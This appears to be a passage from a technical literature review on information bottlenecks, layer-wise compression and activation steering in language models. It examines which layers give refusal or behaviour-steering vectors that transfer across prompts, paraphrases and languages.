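Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2) / N

H(G) is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, as in prompt entropy, but across prompts. They build a second matrix from the vectors that represent the correct next tokens, and estimate

I(T;Y) ≈ H(G_T) + H(G_Y) − H(G_T ∘ G_Y)

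where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the result is rescaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. Each estimate uses only 50 to 100 test examples.

The mutual information estimate depends on how far apart the hidden states are. Suppose two equally likely prompts have different next tokens, and the vectors for those tokens are at right angles. The estimate is 0.81 bits if the two hidden states are also at right angles, but falls to 0.15 bits if they are 18 degrees apart. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the hidden state determines the next token.

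Their clearest comparison uses an artificial arithmetic task. Each example is a sequence of numbers that rises by a fixed step and wraps around after K values, as hours do on a clock, with a random number attached to each term as noise. The model sees nine terms and has to predict the tenth. In training K is always 13, and in the shifted test it is another number from 5 to 25. To measure a layer's accuracy, Chang and colleagues stop the model there and read out its answer. These are the results for the last five layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 12:

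| Layer | Estimated I(T;Y) | Accuracy with K = 13 | Accuracy with other K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.259 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy on familiar sequences rises from 72.9% to 100%, while accuracy on shifted ones falls from 56.9% to 41.4%. The compression argument depends on this pattern, in which an earlier layer is more accurate under distribution shift than a later one. But layer 10 is at 83% relative depth, well past the middle of the network.

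The fall in estimated information is harder to interpret. If layer 12 gives the right answer on every familiar sequence, its hidden state must fully determine that answer, so the true mutual information on those sequences is at its maximum. Accuracy over the whole test set drops only from 71.7% at layer 11 to 70.5% at layer 12, yet the estimate falls by more than half. Most likely, the last layer arranges its hidden states differently, and the estimator registers this as a loss of information.

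The estimate is not a reliable sign of memorization either. When Chang and colleagues deliberately overfitted Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions, the estimate rose again in the final layers. They attribute this rise to memorization, but elsewhere they also attribute a fall in the same layers to it.

Layer 8 gets 40.7% of the shifted sequences right but none of the familiar ones, which is strange for a layer that is learning arithmetic. Copying could explain it. With K = 13, the ten terms are always different, so the answer never appears among the nine terms in the input. With K = 5, the sequence repeats after five terms, so the answer always appears. If every other K and every step size are equally likely, the answer appears in the input for about 49% of the shifted sequences. A layer that only copies a suitable earlier term could therefore score over 40% on the shifted test and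 zero on the familiar one. Layer 10 does slightly better than copying alone would allow, but the difference between it and layer 12 is weak evidence of a more abstract representation of the rule.

In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues froze the fine-tuned models and trained only a scaling factor for each layer's contribution to the residual stream. The final layers got less weight when these factors were trained on shifted data than when they were trained on familiar data. This supports their view that late layers specialize in the training distribution. As in Uselis and Oh's work, finding the better setting required shifted examples. The difference disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B on the arithmetic task, which was easy for that model.

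These results on shift all come from models fine-tuned on a single narrow task, which favors specialization in the last layers. The full layer-by-layer accuracy table is for the smallest model. Shortening GPT-2 Small to 8 layers removed the ridge on a test about family relationships, so the ridge also depends on the model's depth. The developer's assistant was trained on a much wider range of text, so its late layers may not specialize in the same way.

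### Forcing a network to compress

Comparing layers does not show whether compression caused the difference, because layers differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to train networks with different amounts of compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made this practical by replacing the mutual information, which is hard to compute, with a bound that a network can be trained to optimize.

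In their method, the encoder does not produce a fixed hidden state. It produces a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate and draws the hidden state t at random from that distribution. The network minimizes the average of

−log q(y|t) + β D[p(t|x) ‖ q(t)]

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the label y. In the second term, D measures how far the distribution for input x is from a reference distribution q(t), usually a standard bell curve centred on zero. The average of D is at least as large as I(X;T), so reducing that average limits how much information T carries about the input. Unlike in the original formula, β multiplies the compression term here, so a larger β means more compression.

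For one coordinate, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 uses 5.5 bits, because the encoder places this input precisely and far from the centre. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 uses 1.2 bits. The network benefits from precision only where it improves predictions enough to justify the extra bits. This is compression in the strict sense because the hidden state is noisy.

The variational bottleneck charges for all information about the input, including what the label requires. The conditional entropy bottleneck charges only for the superfluous part. As *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) sets out, its objective is to minimize

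I(X;T|Y) − γ I(T;Y)

In practice, the method uses a separate reference distribution q(t|y) for each label. A hidden state can then be far from the centre without penalty, provided that it is close to others with the same label. Lowering the parameter ρ increases compression.

Early results were encouraging. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reported that conditional bottleneck models withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 better than a model trained specifically to resist them, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) compared two strengths of compression on the standard CIFAR-10 test images and on a newly collected set, which is a small natural shift. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the more compressed model, from 97.5% to 93.6%, and by 5.2 points for the less compressed one, from 97.1% to 91.9%. But each figure comes from the best of only three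 trained models.

### Deliberate attacks

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) re-examined claims about how well these models resist attacks. An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. If the error surface is flat or jagged, the gradient doesn't give useful directions and a basic attack fails, even though a small change would fool the network. This problem, called gradient obfuscation, makes defences look stronger than they are.

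Korshunova and colleagues found several signs that attacks on variational bottleneck models were missing changes that would have worked. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to half its full range. That is enough to turn every image plain grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the models scored higher because the attack failed to find such changes. A stronger attack, limited to smaller changes and restarted from many random points, reduced accuracy to zero.

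Under a basic attack on CIFAR-10, some ordinary models without any defence appeared to beat a model trained to resist attacks, which scored 45.8%. Under a combination of stronger attacks, the ordinary models' scores fell to zero. The conditional bottleneck models' scores varied greatly with their random starting point, and the best reached 15.8%. Compression may therefore have helped a little, but Korshunova and colleagues consider their evidence inconclusive.

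*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* had argued against gradient obfuscation because its more compressed model also resisted attacks that were designed on other models and so did not use its gradient. This shows only that those attacks fail, since a change designed for one network may miss the weak points of another. But *CEB Improves Model Robustness* also reported substantial gains on ImageNet images with ordinary corruptions and on difficult natural photographs. Gradient obfuscation cannot explain these gains because nobody used the model's gradient to make the images. The gains are more relevant to the developer's paraphrases and translations than the disputed results on attacks are.

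Korshunova and colleagues also built a simple example that resembles the one with meaning and wording. One feature ranges from −10 to 10 and completely determines the label. A second ranges only from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The ideal summary keeps 1 bit, the sign of the first feature. Their variational bottleneck also relied on the second feature, and shifting that feature by 1 reduced the bottleneck's accuracy. They do not know whether the approximation, the competing terms in the objective or the training procedure caused this. So even a penalty designed to remove misleading information may leave some of it.

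*IB-RAR* (2023) later applied a bottleneck penalty to selected layers it identified as robust, and reported improvements both with and without adversarial training. This suggests that which layers are compressed may matter as well as how much.

### When a bottleneck helps under natural shift

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which compression should help when the data change. They start from invariant risk minimization, another approach to the same problem, which looks for a representation that lets the same classifier make the best possible predictions in every data source. The representation should then avoid features whose relationship with the label changes between sources. For example, a developer might have prompts from several sources, with wording more strongly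 linked to harmfulness in some than in others.

This can fail when meaning determines the label completely. With meaning s and wording w equal to +1 or −1 as before, consider the classifier

sign(s + 0.5w)

The wording term is too small to change the sign, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any source, whatever the correlation between s and w. It therefore passes the invariance test, and adding more sources does not help. But if an unfamiliar language produces a more extreme value, w = −3, a harmful prompt with s = +1 gets a score of −0.5 and the wrong label.

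A bottleneck can break the tie between classifiers that make no mistakes. As in the earlier example, meaning alone predicts the label perfectly and takes fewer bits than meaning and wording together, so the one that keeps the least information ignores wording.

Ahuja and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. The result depends on which features leave the range covered by the training data:

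- If every combination of features in the new data was already possible in training, ordinary training and invariance both work, and relying on wording does no harm.
- If only the misleading features leave that range, ordinary training and invariance can both fail, but adding a bottleneck works.
- If the meaningful features can leave it too, no method can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree outside it.

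The proof for the bottleneck also assumes that the meaningful features are the same in every source and leave a gap between the two classes, and that the misleading features are a linear function of the meaningful ones plus bounded noise. It further assumes that the input is a linear, reversible mixture of the features. A new language could satisfy the condition on ranges if it changed only the features for wording, but a new type of harmful request might not.

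The bottleneck also fails on its own when the meaningful features predict the label imperfectly. In one of their examples, predicting the label takes two meaningful features, each worth 1 bit, and some noise remains. A single misleading feature predicts it better in training and costs only 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore keeps the misleading feature, just as it kept wording in the earlier example with an unreliable cue for meaning. Invariance can reject that feature because its reliability differs between sources. Some problems need both principles, so Ahuja and colleagues combined them by minimizing

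prediction error + λ × (departure from invariance) + γ × (variance of the classifier's output)

The penalty uses variance as a proxy for entropy because variance puts an upper limit on entropy, which a normal distribution reaches. It therefore penalizes how widely the outputs spread, which makes this a form of geometric compression.

They tested each part separately. The numbers below are accuracy on shifted images:

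| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information about the label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

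The results on the two sets of digits match the theory. Where shape determines the label, the bottleneck adds 11.5 points of accuracy and invariance adds about 1. Where colour adds information about the label, ordinary training relies on colour and reaches only 17% accuracy. The bottleneck raises this to 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two labels, and invariance is needed to do better. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did best. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the people who labelled the photographs did not need the background to recognize the objects.

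Combining the two methods can work worse than using the bottleneck alone. In a synthetic task modeled on telling cows from camels against misleading backgrounds, both approaches reduced the error rate from over 40% to zero with three sources of data. With six sources, the error rate was 2% for the bottleneck alone and 43% for the combination.

Ahuja and colleagues also showed that compression can speed up learning. In the simple case with two features, ordinary training eventually stops relying on the misleading one, but very slowly. In one calculation, training with the bottleneck reduced the misleading feature's weight to at most 0.1% of the meaningful feature's weight. After the same amount of time, ordinary training had only reduced it to 9% or more.

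These are the strongest results here in favour of compression, but they come from a penalty that researchers chose and applied to the classifier's output. They do not show that a middle layer of an existing language model has compressed in the same useful way. Fedzechkina and colleagues caution that training may not lead a model to an optimal bottleneck, and that its hidden states may both lose relevant information and keep irrelevant information. Instead of relying on a layer's existing compression, a developer could add such a penalty when fitting a harmfulness classifier to any layer.

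### Recent bottleneck methods

Newer work applies bottlenecks to particular tasks. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a variational bottleneck to detect and reduce hallucinations in models that process images and text. It relies on the usual argument for bottlenecks, but it imposes compression with a penalty, so the chosen layer does not need to be compressed already.

Another way to remove misleading information is to keep it out of the model's context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which a model reads everything written so far, with recursive models that solve each subtask in a separate context. The theory predicts little advantage for recursive models on data like the training data. On new types of data, the ordinary model can fail because it has learned to use text outside the current subtask as a shortcut.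 It could also represent the correct rule, but training favours the shortcut because it is simpler. Isolating the subtask makes that shortcut impossible. Unlike a learned bottleneck, this requires the designer to know in advance which text is irrelevant.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether compression makes interventions more reliable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses only those to predict the species. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct that concept, which changes the species prediction. But the numbers for the concepts often also contain other information about the image, a problem known as concept leakage. A correction may then have an unexpected effect, because the classifier was also using that extra information.

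With Z as the image representation and C as the concepts, Galliamov and colleagues train the model to maximize

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

The last term penalizes leakage. They apply it to the concepts, C, because limiting the information in Z would still let some irrelevant detail pass from Z to C. They tried two versions of the penalty, one based on a variational bound and one on a direct estimate of I(X;C).

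Both versions improved species recognition in all seven variants of the model on a standard set of bird images. The largest gain was from 64.4% to 69.1%. The best score rose from 76.1% to 77.8%, still well below the 91.9% of a model without concepts. On a smaller set of everyday objects and animals, the penalty raised one variant from 79.7% to 86.0%. On a third dataset, which contains animals, most changes were within about a percentage point and several were losses, including a drop from 83.6% to 82.3% for one variant with the variational version.

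They also report less leakage and more predictable effects when people correct concepts. This supports the idea that removing irrelevant information can make an intervention cleaner. However, people had labelled the concepts in advance, and the accuracy scores are for standard test images with no deliberate shift. A refusal vector has no layer of labelled concepts to act on, so the developer has to find a suitable direction in the hidden states of a model that wasn't trained to keep harmfulness separate from wording.

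## Steering experiments that compare layers

To steer an ordinary language model, developers usually compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer, test each vector at its layer, and keep the one that works best. In early experiments, the best layer was near the middle. Compression could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that the layer has to be late enough to represent the concept and early enough for the remaining layers to act on the change. In later experiments, the best layer depended on the concept and even on the individual prompt, which fits the simpler explanation better.

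### From a single pair to a layer sweep

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which makes a steering vector by subtracting the hidden state for one text from the hidden state for another. Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which averages these differences over many pairs of texts. Zou and colleagues proposed the name representation engineering for the wider practice of reading and changing a model's behaviour through whole hidden states instead of single neurons.

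*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of this method. Each training example is a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. Appending each letter in turn produces two hidden states at the final token, and the steering vector is the average difference between them over all questions. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, because the vector might otherwise represent the letter.

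Steering vectors become more consistent when they are averaged over more examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples of the same behaviour varied widely. With 200 to 500 examples, a fresh sample gave almost the same vector, with a similarity above 0.99. A vector from a single pair therefore contains a lot that is specific to that pair.

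Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets about personality traits, AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness, and tried them at every layer of two chat models. Like Rimsky and colleagues, they found the best layer "remarkably consistent" across datasets. They chose layer 13 of 32 (41% relative depth) in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of 40 (53%) in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

### Why the middle can win without compression

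Tan and colleagues expected steering to work best at the layer whose level of abstraction matches the concept, since the model has not yet computed the concept in earlier layers. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) plotted harmful and harmless prompts along a common direction in Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and moved somewhat closer together towards the end.

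Steering at very late layers has a different problem, because little computation remains to turn the change into behaviour. That would explain why Wang and colleagues found that adding the "joy" vector at the last layer had no more effect than adding a random one, even though probes detected emotions most accurately there.

A small calculation shows how these two limits produce a peak. Let x be relative depth, from 0 to 1. Assume that the concept's strength in the hidden state grows in proportion to x, and that the influence of a change on the output shrinks in proportion to 1 − x. The effect of steering is then proportional to

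x(1 − x)

The calculated effect, which does not depend on compression, is largest at 50% depth and is still 84% of that maximum at 30% or 70%. The peak moves to 20% if a concept reaches full strength at that depth, and to 80% if the concept only starts to form at 60%.

The two explanations make different predictions about other concepts. The dip in prompt entropy starts at the same layer for every text, because the first token's vector grows there. If that dip made steering work, steering should work best in the same region for every concept. If steering depends on where a concept forms and how many layers remain, the best layer should change with the concept.

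All of Tan and colleagues' tests used the same answer format, which may explain why their results consistently seem to favour a single region. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely correct and incorrect answers to factual questions were at each layer. In several models, both probabilities stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Earlier work similarly found that each model has particular layers where it starts to promote the answer tokens of a multiple-choice question. The layer that suited 40 datasets in Llama may therefore be where Llama starts selecting between the answer letters, whatever the question is about.

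### Transfer to new instructions

Tan and colleagues measure a vector's effect by taking the model's score for the wanted answer minus its score for the other one. They compute this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line, and call its slope steerability. If the score difference rises steadily from −2 to 4 over this range, steerability is 2. A negative slope, which they call anti-steerability, means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

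They then instructed the model either to show the behaviour or not to show it, in the system prompt or before the user's question. They took vectors fitted on plain prompts and tested them on prompts where the user gave such an instruction. They also fitted vectors under a system prompt that asked for one thing and tested them when the user asked for the opposite.

To isolate transfer, they compare the old vector with one fitted on the new prompts:

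relative steerability = (steerability of the old vector on the new prompts) / (steerability of a new vector on the new prompts)

Suppose an English vector has a steerability of 2 on English prompts and 1 on Tajik prompts, while a vector fitted on Tajik prompts reaches 1.25 on Tajik prompts. The English vector's relative steerability on Tajik prompts is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. Most of its drop from 2 to 1 would come from Tajik prompts being harder to steer at that layer, and the rest from the vector being English.

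Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen, and brittle for several concepts. Transfer also tended to be worse when the new instruction changed the model's own behaviour more, although this correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). That is a problem for safety, because a developer most needs the vector on prompts that make the model behave unusually.

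Results varied greatly between questions even when the instructions stayed the same. For several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of this variation depended on whether the wanted answer was (A) or (B), or "Yes" or "No". The preferred letter differed between datasets, and randomizing the letters in the training data did not remove the effect.

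This is some evidence against claim 2, that middle layers discard surface detail. Answer order is a very superficial feature of a prompt, yet the effect of steering near the middle of the network still depended on it. Balancing the training data can remove the answer's letter from the steering vector, but it does not control how the vector affects later layers when the wanted answer is (B).

The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues therefore regard steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. They tested transfer at only one layer per model, so their results show that a middle-layer vector can transfer, but not that it transfers better than one from another depth.

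### What predicts a good vector

Braun and colleagues looked for the reason in the hidden states. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets, always at layer 13. On average across the datasets, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction for about a third of test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual datasets.

Two properties of the training data predicted success. One was directional agreement, or how closely the difference for each question pointed in the same direction as the final vector. The other was how well the vector separated hidden states with the behaviour from those without it. They measured separation with the discriminability index:

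d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (standard deviation within a group)

If the two groups' averages are at 1 and −1 along the vector and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2% of examples. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the threshold misclassifies 31%. On datasets with higher agreement and better separation, steering had larger effects and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

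A high d′ means that each group's hidden states cluster tightly relative to the distance between the groups. This resembles the geometric compression that Goldfeld and colleagues found in small classifiers, so it gives the compression argument some support. But Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours at one layer, so their results don't directly answer the developer's question, which is about one behaviour at different layers. Their tests also used the same kind of question as the training data.

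They also built vectors from seven types of prompt, for example with or without an instruction to show the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well on average. So a behaviour does not have one correct direction at layer 13 that every method recovers. Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes unreliable steering to the use of one fixed direction, as Abdullaev and colleagues do.

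Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that a few tokens dominate the average used to build a steering vector, so the vector captures particular words more than the theme they were meant to illustrate. They give more weight to the training examples that contribute most to the model's representation of the concept, as estimated from how the model's errors would change. Their method did better than related methods at reducing toxicity, introducing a chosen object and increasing truthfulness. If they are right, wording can affect a steering vector because of how researchers build it, even at a layer that represents meaning well.

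### Results in other model families

Most of these findings come from one or two models. Da Silva and colleagues tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, compares token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the network.

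Earlier results for DoLa came from the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helps Llama 7B, raising its score on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. Among nine other models, only Pythia improved. Five stayed the same and three got worse, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, which fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because correct and incorrect answers start to become more likely at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one does little to distinguish them.

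The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is a hidden state copied from a prompt with examples, and a function vector is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer in each model. Performance varied widely between model families and sizes, and many models showed no improvement. The results don't show that contrastive activation addition would fail in the same models, because it is a different method. But they make it risky to assume that a layer or method that works in Llama will work in another family.

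### The best layer for each concept

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, tested whether rank-1 steering, which adds a single vector, needs different layers for different concepts. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 20 concepts such as apathy, economics and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. The models wrote free text instead of choosing between two letters, and a language model scored the text.

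For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences at every layer. Robertson and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences and called it alignment. They measured alignment at the last token of the prompt but built the steering vectors from the responses.

The best layer for steering differed between concepts, as the simpler account predicts. Steering was much more likely to work well at layers with high alignment. Braun and colleagues had compared behaviours at a single layer, and this result extends theirs to comparisons between layers.

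Their two measures are closely related. If N differences all have length 1 and their average pairwise similarity is c, the length of their mean is

√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)c)

which is close to √c when N is large. This is also the average similarity between a single difference and the steering vector. With N = 500 and c = 0.25, the average difference has a similarity of about 0.5 with the vector.

High alignment is a form of spectral compression, because it means that at least a share c of the differences' total squared length lies along one direction. Unlike prompt entropy, alignment measures how hidden states change when the concept is added, so a very large hidden state at the first token does not affect it.

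Robertson and colleagues used alignment to narrow the search for a good layer and strength. An optimizer could try 50 combinations of the two in each run. Limiting it to the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the average number of attempts needed to reach 95% of the run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and barely changed the best score. In Gemma 2 2B, 15 layers are more than half the network, so the limit excludes fewer than half the layers. The reduction was greatest in the 70-billion-parameter model, which had the most layers to search. Comparing these results with a search over 15 middle layers would show how much alignment adds to the simple rule of steering near the middle.

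The restriction noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100. These drops mostly occurred when alignment in the prompt and alignment in the response followed unrelated patterns across the layers.

Some concepts stayed hard to steer even after a good search. To explain them, Robertson and colleagues divided the average similarity between differences from the same question by the average over all pairs. They call the ratio granularity:

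granularity = (similarity within a question) / (similarity over all pairs)

If differences have a similarity of 0.8 within a question and 0.7 across questions, granularity is 1.14. If the similarity across questions is only 0.2, granularity is 3.9. In that case, the prompts produce similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so the average doesn't fit any question well. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (correlation of −0.46) and took longer to optimize (correlation of 0.44).

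Granularity measures something close to what the developer needs to know. A refusal vector should work for questions about both fraud and weapons, so the direction from harmless to harmful should be similar for both topics. Robertson and colleagues did not design their test around paraphrases or languages, but before steering, the developer could apply the same formula at every layer to differences computed from English, Bashkir and Tajik prompts.

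### The best layer for each prompt

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) looked for the best layer for each prompt, using 13 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues and the same two models. Picking the best layer for every prompt in hindsight raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, which has 40. For some prompts it was near the start of the network and for others near the end.

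They also proved that this can happen, using a model with only four tokens and three layers. In a simpler example, one layer holds a number h, and the next layer doubles it and replaces any negative result with zero. If h is 1, the second layer holds 2. Adding 1 before the doubling raises this to 4, while adding 1 after it gives only 3, so the earlier layer is better. If h is −3, adding 1 before the doubling has no effect, because the result is still negative and becomes zero. Adding 1 afterwards changes the value from 0 to 1, so the later layer is better.

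The gains of 55% and 86% overstate what a developer could achieve, because nobody knows in advance which layer will work best for a new prompt. Picking the best layer for each prompt also produces a gain when the differences between layers are random. If steerability varied independently between layers, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its average, the best of 32 layers would beat the average by about 50%, even if no layer were consistently better than the others.

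Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt. They trained this selector only on plain prompts and then tested it with added instructions like those that Tan and colleagues used. Average steerability was as follows:

| Added instruction | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
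|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System prompt discourages it | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User encourages it | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User discourages it | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

On plain prompts, the predicted layer raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far less than choosing the layer in hindsight did. The advantage remained under all four shifts in both models. It also reversed some failures. For example, when the user discouraged openness, steering Qwen towards it at the fixed layer made the model less open, but steering at the predicted layers made it more open.

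A larger effect did not always mean better transfer. When the user discouraged the behaviour, steering Llama at the fixed layer kept 82% of its original effect, compared with 78% at the predicted layers. The predicted layers still had the larger effect because their original effect was larger. In the other seven comparisons, the predicted layers kept about the same share as the fixed layer or more. These percentages also include any change in how steerable the prompts are, a change that relative steerability would remove.

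Adapting the vector to each prompt helped more than adapting the layer. Learn to Steer, which predicts a different vector for every prompt, reached 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen at a fixed layer. In Qwen, however, it lost more of its effect when the user added an instruction, and fell slightly behind an ordinary vector at a predicted layer. Combining the two methods gave the best results in both models.

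The test closest to the developer's case used open-ended answers and a vector meant to make them safer. At the best fixed layer in Llama, steerability was about zero, and the vector pushed only 48% of prompts in the right direction. With a layer predicted for each prompt, steerability rose to 0.86 and the share to 56%, with a wide margin of error. In Qwen, the fixed layer worked much better, and predicting the layer raised the share from 67% to 69%. Even with predicted layers, the vector moved a large minority of prompts the wrong way.

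A selector trained on English prompts would also have to pick good layers for Tajik ones, but it can choose only layers that were best for at least one training prompt. Gadgil and colleagues mention this restriction as a possible weakness on new data.

### A transformer with bottlenecks in every layer

All these experiments use the existing layers of ordinary models. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) instead trained transformers with a bottleneck in every layer. Each bottleneck represents the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large fixed list, and passes only that representation to the layer's feed-forward component. "Parity" refers to an efficient way of computing each feature's direction, based on whether certain counts of binary digits are odd or even.

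The bottleneck might remove small side effects of a steering vector. Suppose a hidden state has feature scores of 5, 4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bottleneck keeps the two highest. A vector that adds 6 to the third feature and 0.5 to the fourth changes the scores to 5, 4, 6.3 and 0.7. The bottleneck then keeps the first and third features, which preserves the intended change and removes the small side effect on the fourth. But it also removes the second feature, and adding only 2 to the third would have had no effect.

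Mack and colleagues steered a bottleneck model and an ordinary transformer with a similar prediction error at different strengths, and had a language model judge how strongly the target concept appeared and how fluent the text was. The highest concept score was about 0.23 for the bottleneck model and 0.18 for the transformer. The bottleneck model's fluency also fell much more slowly as the steering strength increased. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of the steered hidden state. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone can't confirm this explanation.

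This is the closest test of whether an engineered bottleneck improves steering, but the bottleneck does not compress in either of the usual senses. It limits how many features are active at once, but there are many more possible features than dimensions in the hidden state. It also acts only on the input to the feed-forward component, so the residual stream still carries the full steered vector past it, and attention can read everything in the stream.

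Every layer has a bottleneck, so the result does not favour the middle layers. The steering test also did not involve a shift in the prompts. Mack and colleagues estimate that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary transformer of similar ability. A developer would have to retrain an existing model to add such bottlenecks.

### Average effect, transfer and damage

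When researchers call a layer the best for steering, they usually mean that steering there has the largest average effect on prompts like those used to build the vector. The average can hide prompts where steering has the opposite effect. A vector that raises the score difference by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of 1.5. A vector that raises it by 1 on every prompt has a smaller average effect, but a developer who needs reliable refusals might prefer it.

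A different layer could transfer best. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Ivanova tested transfer at more than one layer per model. Gadgil and colleagues compared a fixed layer with layers chosen for each prompt. Their results show that the choice of layer matters under distribution shift, but not which single layer transfers best. To identify that layer, the developer would have to calculate relative steerability at every layer, using a vector fitted on the new prompts for comparison.

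Steering may do the least damage at yet another layer. Damage depends partly on how far steering moves the hidden state from those the model normally produces. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this distance for function vectors in one Qwen setting and one Llama setting. They gave each model examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by intervening inside the network.

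Replacing the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the unscrambled prompt had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. Adding a steering vector of a natural size was similarly ineffective. In Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change and had 54% of the effect of replacing the state at every remaining layer. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and had 82% of the effect.

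In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts averaged (1, 1) and harmful ones (3, 1). A push 26 times as long as the natural change would move the average harmless prompt to (53, 1), far beyond either group. Even if the layer separates meaning from wording in the hidden states it normally produces, that may be of little help in predicting how later layers respond to a state so far away.

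Some steering works with smaller changes. In contrastive activation addition, a strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two groups, and Tan and colleagues went no higher than 1.5. Gadgil and colleagues found no substantial loss of fluency or coherence in open-ended answers at a strength of 1. Shih and colleagues chose their two settings because steering had a strong effect there, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

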